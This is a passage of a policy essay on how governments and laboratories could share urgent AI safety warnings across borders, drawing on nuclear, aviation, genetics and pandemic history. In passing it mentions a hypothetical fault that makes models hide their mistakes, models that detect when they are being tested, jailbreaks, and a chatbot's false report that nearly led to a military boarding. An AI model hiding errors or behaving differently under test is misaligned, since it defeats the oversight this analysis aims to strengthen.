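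A government can rarely hide a large nuclear accident for long, because neighbouring countries have instruments that detect radiation. Swedish alarms exposed Chernobyl within two days. No instrument in another country would detect the hidden-mistakes fault, so an AI treaty that relied on each government to report its own findings would lack the pressure that makes the nuclear convention work. A duty like the convention's would also begin too late for most AI safety findings, because it applies only once an accident has happened or is likely.

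### Which of these conditions AI shares

Nuclear companies keep paying for INPO partly because an accident at any other company's plant would hurt them too. AI companies are less exposed to each other's accidents. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring harsh regulation for all of them, but no law makes Google pay towards damage done by OpenAI's agents. No insurer is known to require frontier developers to accept inspection by their rivals.

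AI also lacks an established neutral host. NASA is a suitable host for ASRS because it can't punish pilots and doesn't run an airline. The AI safety institutes come closest, at least where they have no enforcement powers. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan would look more like INPO, but INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant. The oil spill commission insisted that a similar body for oil companies be separate from the industry's main lobby group, which had a long record of opposing safety rules. A neutral host still depends on whoever funds it. In June 2025 some pilots feared cuts to ASRS, although Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, relayed an assurance that the government was only carrying out a routine review.

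AI has even fewer operators than nuclear power. The chief executives of the leading companies could meet as one small group and put pressure on a careless member, as nuclear chief executives did through INPO. But with so few companies, it is nearly impossible to keep a company anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas a report about an unusual training method might fit only one laboratory even after an analyst has removed every name. An AI version of ASRS could protect a reporting employee's identity more easily than the company's.

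Frontier developers also deal with one another repeatedly, as utilities and airlines do. But a utility expects to run a reactor for decades, and in 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that could not take one another's customers. AI companies compete for customers, and those that expect the race to end soon have less reason to return favours. Airlines share safety information even though they compete, but a laboratory might reveal some of its plans by warning others about a training fault, whereas an airline reveals none by reporting a confusing chart.

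The pace of AI is another obstacle to copying INPO. INPO's inspectors visit fixed sites, where a small number of familiar designs run for decades, so visits every two years are frequent enough. In that time, an AI company may release several generations of models and change its training methods with each one. Inspectors would have to be there almost continuously, as METR's staff now are at Anthropic.

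## How well has it worked in physics, biology and public health?

Pilots and nuclear operators report dangers to existing organisations. Scientists have sometimes had no such organisation to turn to, and have had to decide for themselves whether to warn others, publish or say nothing.

### Szilard asks for silence

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow and perhaps make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking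 precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. No cable came for weeks, so the French team assumed that Szilard had given up, and they published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing but asked the *Physical Review* to hold back its papers.

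Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a detailed plan on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. The date of receipt would prove who was first, much as it would for a report lodged with a neutral party. Physicists would also send copies to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to go along with it despite his doubts.

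Joliot replied in early April that his opinion was "to publish now". His team believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind it, and Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. If the French waited and someone else published, they could lose the credit and the money they needed for work on nuclear power. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the French team's discovery first. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. In both accounts, Joliot had reason to think that others were already publishing.

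On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

The French team's refusal alone defeated the plan, but the team had been given little reason to trust it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

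### What silence hid, and what it gave away

A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war had begun. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send him any paper on uranium that might be risky to publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* dates his proposal to April, and Weart dates it to about June. Breit circulated each paper to a small committee and told the editor its decision. Participation was voluntary, but within weeks of starting, the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

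By then, physicists had already kept their most valuable finding secret. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep quiet. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publication might have corrected their mistake, though the German project had other problems too. The secrecy also left British allies with the mistaken view, which they took from French refugees, that carbon was a poor choice.

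Breit promised that authors could eventually publish with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had wanted to go further and pay young physicists who were not yet established. Two papers on the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 and appeared in April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the delay did not deprive them of credit. Five years without publications might have been harder for a less famous scientist.

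Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on uranium and concluded that other countries were working on a bomb. He wrote to officials and to Stalin in 1941 and 1942. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that the government's wartime plenipotentiary for science remembered these letters as an essential reason for starting the Soviet project.

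That may give Flerov too much credit. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway says that a spy sent Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible in October 1941. Officials did nothing with it at first, and Stalin approved a project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived. The censorship was also not much of a secret. TIME reported its announcement and the thinning of the *Physical Review*. Soviet physicists had also learned from published research. A paper by Rudolf Peierls on the amount of material needed for a chain reaction helped two of them calculate that 10 kilograms of uranium might be enough for a bomb.

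If an AI laboratory that regularly published on one training method suddenly stopped, its rivals could draw a similar conclusion. Silence about the hidden-mistakes fault would be less revealing, because nobody expects papers about it.

### A pause that held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into material that could infect bacteria. The letter also called for safety rules and an international meeting.

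As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Berg had advantages that Szilard lacked. His co-signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and were giving up some of their own experiments. The pause covered only some of the work, and the promised meeting gave people reason to expect the pause to end.

Even so, Europeans were suspicious. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote a Swiss biologist who recalled that a colleague suspected the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring the technique while discouraging others from taking it up. Berg invited Europeans to help organise the Asilomar meeting because he thought non-Americans had to take part in writing its recommendations. European governments contributed about $6,000 towards travel.

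About 150 people, mostly American scientists but also 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). Lawyers warned them that if they did not act, others would step in, Michigan Public (2025) reports. The scientists agreed to postpone the riskiest experiments and resume most others under precautions that increased with the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared dangers failed to appear. European biologists pressed for similar rules at home, partly so that neither side would gain an advantage.

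China was absent from the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Soviet Union sent three scientists, but its government was planning secret weapons research with the same technique. The organisers had ruled out biological weapons as a topic because a 1972 treaty already covered them, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one participant recalls that many of them met again 25 years later and agreed that the meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety. However, that focus left out the people most likely to misuse the technique on purpose.

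### Human DNA, published daily

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read all human DNA. Its data were not dangerous, but laboratories had reasons to withhold them while writing papers or applying for patents. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed to put new DNA sequences in public databases, preferably within 24 hours.

John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States had shared data this way while working on the DNA of a small worm. Daily release helped laboratories find errors and avoid duplicating work. But the agreement also depended on funders. In a 2018 history, Kathryn Maxson Jones, Rachel Ankeny and Robert Cook-Deegan found that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for about 90% of the project's human sequencing. Both built rapid release into their funding policies. Germany, France and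 Japan had existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release and had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

The funders' conditions worked only on laboratories that wanted their money or a place in the project. Celera, a company founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome privately, used the public data and sold access to its own. No funder has comparable power over frontier AI developers, though a government that buys their models could use its contracts to require them to share warnings quickly.

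### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

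In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations. It feared someone could use them to make a pandemic virus. Health officials in countries with bird flu could use the same details to look for the mutations in wild viruses, so the board wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to people who needed them.

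Nobody had a system for sharing the redacted details with selected people. Setting one up would have meant deciding who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop hundreds of recipients from passing the details on. Export controls and freedom of information laws made this harder. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly, and favoured publishing in full after a delay. Some countries that would have received redacted papers had supplied the viruses that scientists study. Indonesia, where Fouchier's original strain came from, had stopped sharing samples for a time in 2007 because companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford.

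The board reversed its decision in March, after the authors revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, and board members had heard more about the benefits of publication. The difficulty of sharing redacted details also influenced the decision. Both papers were public by the end of June.

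Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and later extended it to about a year. Unlike Berg's pause, it began after the worrying work was complete. If an AI safety institute wants to give selected testers abroad a method of drawing out a dangerous skill, it should agree on the recipients and the terms before anyone finds the method.

### A warning about something that doesn't exist

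In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might fail too. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

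Some members of the group had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, which made the warning more convincing, just as the inventors' signatures had helped Berg's. The group also released a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check its reasoning. Publicity may have given somebody a bad idea, but nobody could act on it soon, and no large companies had products to defend yet.

Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the subject in 2025, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, though such recommendations aren't binding. Scientists have found it harder to agree on where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but some of the research that produces them would also help someone build a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who works on these molecules, has defended such research and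 thinks a mirror organism is a long way off.

### A duty to report within a day

Since 2007, the revised International Health Regulations have required governments to warn one another of disease outbreaks. Governments strengthened the old rules after China concealed the first months of the SARS epidemic. The regulations now bind 196 countries.

When a possible emergency comes to a government's attention, it has 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

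- Could the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely to spread to other countries?
- Is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. This duty begins earlier than the one in the 1986 nuclear convention, because a government must report an unusual cluster of cases before it knows the cause. WHO can also act on news reports or tips from doctors, ask the government to confirm them and, if the government refuses to cooperate, share the information with other countries. However, WHO cannot fine a government or inspect a country without permission.

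The coronavirus pandemic tested these rules. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice the city's health authority had posted online. It asked China for information the next day and received details on 3 January. The same day, Chinese health officials ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission.

Laboratories outside China needed the genome of the COVID-19 virus to make tests and vaccines. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced it by 5 January 2020 and told the authorities. On 11 January, with Zhang's agreement, his Australian colleague Edward Holmes posted the sequence on a public website. China's official laboratories released their own sequences soon afterwards. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before China released it. The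 International Health Regulations required countries to keep sending WHO detailed information, including laboratory results, but did not mention genomes.

Within two days of Holmes's post, Moderna and the NIH had settled the design of a vaccine. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the post. He received honours abroad, but in 2024 he slept outside his laboratory to protest an eviction. The 24-hour duty applies to governments, so it did not protect Zhang, whose own government wanted him to wait.

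### South Africa reports Omicron

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a coronavirus variant with an unusual number of mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and told the public the next day. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries, and dozens of other governments soon imposed similar bans.

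South Africa's foreign ministry compared the travel bans to punishing the country for its skill at sequencing. Dutch officials soon found the variant in a sample taken on 19 November, which showed that it had already spread elsewhere. The bans may have slowed its arrival in some countries, but southern Africa lost tourists at the start of its summer season. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the sequencing, warned that cancelled flights could also cut off the chemicals his laboratories needed to track the variant.

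Under the International Health Regulations, governments may not restrict travel more than they need to, and those that go beyond WHO's advice and seriously disrupt travel must explain their reasons. WHO can ask them to reconsider, but it cannot compensate the country that reported the variant. Other countries saw that they could lose their flights if they looked for variants and announced one.

### Credit for data, and vaccines for viruses

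One way to encourage sharing is to guarantee credit. GISAID, a database for virus genomes, was founded in 2008 for scientists who feared that others would use their flu data to publish first. Anyone can download a sequence from an ordinary public database such as GenBank without saying who they are, but GISAID's users must identify themselves, acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. They may not pass the data on. By 2023, researchers had put more than 15 million coronavirus sequences in GISAID, including many from countries that had been reluctant to share.

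The same control over access has caused most of the complaints about GISAID. Scientists have objected that it is unclear who governs it, how it decides to suspend a user, and who would hear an appeal. In March 2023 it suspended researchers who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. The data showed traces of raccoon dogs, which can carry the virus. GISAID said the researchers had broken its terms on collaboration. They denied this, and GISAID later restored their access. An AI clearinghouse could adopt similar rules on credit, but it would need an independent appeals process, because a laboratory that lost access might miss a warning.

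Crediting scientists doesn't get vaccines to their countries. Governments are trying to address this in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Under a planned annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, countries would quickly share dangerous germs and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them, with at least half of that donated. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex.

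Negotiators missed their first deadline. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories, but they differ on where to keep samples and data, and on when a user would start to owe something in return. Countries also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators had still not agreed which germs the annex should cover. In November they again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

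James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks the bargain is badly designed. A company can often get the same virus from another source, so a country that withholds its sample has little leverage, and conditions on access slow scientists developing vaccines. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) proposes instead that governments impose the duty to share when a company asks them to approve or buy its product. This would separate the warning from the payment, but a country that shared first would have to trust other governments to impose the duty later.

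### What the first to speak gains or loses

Suppose a country discovers a new variant. If it reports first, it expects to lose 10 units from travel bans and gain credit worth 3, a net loss of 7. If another country reports first, it expects to lose only 2. There is a 50% chance that another country will report within a week. If it waits that week and then reports only if no one else has, its expected loss is 4.5, so it has a reason to wait.

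In this example, the country should report at once only if the credit is worth more than 8, the extra loss from being first. The chance that somebody else will report changes how much the country gains by waiting, but not whether waiting is the better choice. Real governments also care about saving lives, and South Africa reported promptly although it might have guessed what would follow.

Laboratory A faces a similar choice over the hidden-mistakes fault. If it is the only one to announce the fault, customers may move to laboratory B, which has the same fault in its models but has not looked for it. A private warning would let all four laboratories test their models before any of them went public. Customers and regulators could also ask every developer whether it had run the test, and treat a refusal to answer as worse than an honest yes. Governments did roughly the opposite when they closed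 their borders to the countries that were best at finding variants.

Rewarding researchers too much for speaking first can also do harm. Joliot had a strong incentive to publish a dangerous result quickly, because a scientist who waited could lose the credit. Breit's committee reduced this pressure by promising to preserve each paper's original date. A dated private warning could reduce the same pressure on a researcher who finds a working jailbreak.

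## What do scientists and governments share across borders?

Scientists already share most AI safety research with foreign rivals by publishing it. Laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou can read a paper on the day it is posted online, and nobody has to decide which countries may read it. Many AI papers also have authors in more than one country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign author.

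Publishing would suit the hidden-mistakes fault, because a paper would reach the Chinese developers that the Frontier Model Forum's exchange leaves out. A full paper can take months to write. A two-page note could go out in a day, but busy laboratories might overlook or doubt it. Publishing is a poor way to share an unfixed jailbreak or a method of drawing out a dangerous skill, so researchers who find one need a private way to reach people abroad.

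### A yearly report and a series of meetings

The "State of the Science" report that Britain proposed at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A panel of advisers nominated by governments and international bodies comments on the drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what it says. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, as did the EU and the UN.

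The International AI Safety Report summarises research already published by others. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025 and covered work published up to 5 December 2024. In the eight weeks between those dates, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on several hard tests, so Bengio added a note about the results at the front. The team later began issuing shorter updates between editions.

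More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, published in February 2026. It reported that models had become more likely to detect when people were testing them, which means a test can miss a dangerous ability. It also reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. According to TIME, the United States declined to back this edition, although it had backed the first.

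The report helps governments argue from the same facts, but it can't deliver an urgent warning. It relies on published research, so a finding is already public by the time the report includes it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings that have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have taken part. Participants attend as individuals, although some advise their governments. They sign a statement at the end of each meeting.

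In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. An AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Nor should it be able to mislead its designers about whether it might do these things. In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies together, with national authorities that would register advanced models and agree on warning signs. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to show that a powerful model is safe before deploying it, and on governments to agree on red lines that others could check.

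These statements aren't binding, and a group that meets about once a year can't deliver a warning within days. The friendships may be more useful. In 1939 Joliot ignored Szilard's plan partly because no physicist he trusted had written to him about it. A scientist in Beijing who has spent a week arguing with Bengio would probably take his call seriously, and could pass the message to a Chinese developer that evening. But this would depend on a few people being available and willing. It might also be harder for a Chinese scientist to warn an American, because of rules such as China's ban on sending unpublished software flaws to most foreign organisations.

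### What the government testers share

Ten governments' AI safety institutes or similar offices formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its main work is finding better ways to test advanced AI.

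The members have tested models together several times. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. Small differences in how each team ran the tests changed the scores.

A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested how two models responded to harmful requests in ten languages. The models' safeguards were often a little weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. People also had to check the grades that AI systems gave the answers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of private information. Testers found they needed to read what an agent had done at each step, because the final result could hide a dangerous action or an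 accidental failure.

All of this would make urgent news easier to use, though none of it was itself urgent news about an unreleased model. Suppose Britain's institute sends a test for hidden mistakes to Japan's. If the two institutes already know why their scores differ, the Japanese testers can run the test quickly and know what a bad score means.

The members have not promised to send one another such a test. At their first meeting, they committed to sharing research findings, results of their own evaluations, technical tools and ways of interpreting tests. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that they agreed to do so only "as appropriate". Each institute decides what is appropriate, so one that found a dangerous fault and told nobody would not be breaking a commitment.

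### Easy, uncertain and high-trust information

Thurnherr proposed a way for the British and American institutes to make these decisions. Both countries have frontier developers, so their institutes learn things that the rest of the network cannot. If sharing a piece of information would be useful, the institute asks two questions about it:

- Does it contain a company's private information?
- Could it speed up AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked?

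If the answer to both is no, the institute shares the information with the whole network. If either answer is a clear yes, it withholds the information by default, though it may tell a trusted ally. Everything else needs a case-by-case decision.

| Category | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ("no brainers") | Definitions of an AI incident; standards for tests and for estimating risk; testing software; lessons about running an institute | Little to leak, and common standards make later cooperation easier |
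| Uncertain ("gray area") | Unfinished safety research; forecasts of what models will be able to do; detailed test methods; test results for models already on the market | Useful to other institutes, but some details could help a rival or a criminal |
| High trust | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; reports of break-ins at AI companies; model weights | A leak could help someone steal a model, or make companies stop cooperating |

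An institute that cannot force a developer to hand over information depends on the developer's goodwill, and the developer may share less next time if its secrets reach a competitor through a foreign institute. Thurnherr also warns that if every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same thing, so some duplicated work is worth keeping.

Most urgent findings, including the hidden-mistakes fault, would fall in the lower two rows of the table. Laboratory A's training records are private, so a full description of the fault would probably count as high-trust information, and the institute would keep it from most of the network. A test that detects hidden mistakes, shared without the records, would be an uncertain case. The institute could therefore ask A for a version of the warning that contains only the test.

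Thurnherr's categories are broad, and she recommends dividing them further. She also expects the framework to need frequent changes. For example, if governments gained the power to demand information from developers, an institute would have less reason to worry about losing developers' goodwill. Thurnherr weighs the danger of sharing more carefully than the danger of delay, and the framework has no separate rule for a finding that will lose its value in a week.

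### Where rivals could work together

Thurnherr was writing mainly about friendly governments. She and 21 others also wrote the Bucknall paper, a study led from Oxford that examined what technical safety work rivals such as the United States and China could do together. Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that testers are trying to protect. And a hostile partner could use its access for sabotage.

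They then compared four areas of work:

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see secret equipment; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government or company may shape the rules to suit itself | Easier |
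| Infrastructure | A computing centre for joint safety research | A partner may use it to build dangerous systems, or tamper with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking skill | The techniques that draw out the skill may improve the rival's models | Harder |

Verification, in their sense, means checking a claim someone has already made. If a developer said it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verification method would confirm or refute this, while an evaluation might try to discover what the data were. Because both sides can agree in advance on the claim to check, verification need not reveal much else.

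The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over one another's territory to look at military sites, but only with approved sensors that showed no more than an agreed level of detail. In the AI version, a partner who helped design a method could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people to find the flaws.

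Shared protocols score well because they record what both sides already know, so they should give neither side a new capability. With a common definition of an incident, each country could use its own reporting system and still understand the other's reports. The two sides would still have to agree on who should receive a report, what it should contain and how serious an event must be to be reported.

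These are reasoned judgements about risk. The study did not measure how much information leaked from past projects or compare the benefits of the four areas. It did not recommend avoiding evaluations and infrastructure altogether. Tests for false or biased answers, for instance, reveal much less than tests of hacking skill. Verification is easier to agree on than to carry out, because methods for mathematically proving that software behaves as intended cannot yet handle a large language model in open-ended use, and methods for checking how a company has used its chips are at an early stage.

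Verification and protocols are relatively safe for rivals to work on together because they exchange little new information. Sharing an urgent finding means revealing new information, so although agreeing on definitions and forms prepares both sides for a warning, someone still has to decide to send it.

### The case against any cooperation

Some people think that cooperating with a rival on AI will reveal how to build more capable systems, whatever the topic. The history of AI offers some support for this view. Researchers promoted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, partly to make models behave as people intend, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" helped testers find out what it could do, and developers then built the same idea into their products.

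Contact between people can leak more information than an agreed exchange of documents does. In von Hippel's study, steelmakers gave away a profitable method at a trade meeting, and a list of permitted topics would not have stopped them. AI researchers who meet to discuss a fault in training may also learn what the other side is building and which approaches have failed.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. On this view, even a small leak reduces safety.

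How much this matters depends on what the rival would have learned anyway. In the hidden-mistakes case, A warns others about a training step they already use, so the warning gives them very little capability. It might make their models more reliable, and therefore better products. Without it, though, a Chinese company would keep deploying models that hide mistakes, and people in America may use those models too. The objection is much stronger against joint work on elicitation, or long visits between engineers, than against a two-page warning. It is a good reason to choose carefully what to send, but it doesn't justify withholding everything.

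### A channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement gave the two governments a regular way to warn each other about an AI accident.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent put a US proposal for an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks did not cover US controls on chip exports. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first dialogue on AI, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that the ministry expected to continue the discussion within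 the two countries' trade talks.

President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, and the two governments then announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical texts, which set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. It says the next exchange will take place "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November". The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

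A near miss may have made the idea more attractive. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a story CNN published two days before the Manhattan meeting. In that account, American military analysts used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it was baseless. The Pentagon would not comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they were unaware of the matter. The commentary links the story to the agreement because of its timing, but neither government has connected the two.

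The September agreement left the practical questions for later. Chinese negotiators had been short of time and planned to deal with specifics in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It lists what the two sides needed to settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, and how quickly;
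- what information the report must contain;
- what happens if a country fails to report.

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming talks. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

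A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. The Chinese commentary on the cargo ship raises another open question, whether each country may decide for itself what is serious. If so, the channel will have the same weakness as the 1986 nuclear convention, under which the country that has the accident judges whether its neighbours need to know.

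### Did the November talks take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or a new round of the dialogue. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is a rule about using AI, not about sharing warnings.

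The evidence for a wider agreement is weak. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" without specifying them, and neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions them. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

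On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site 财新网, still described the next China–US AI dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri wanted the dialogue to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

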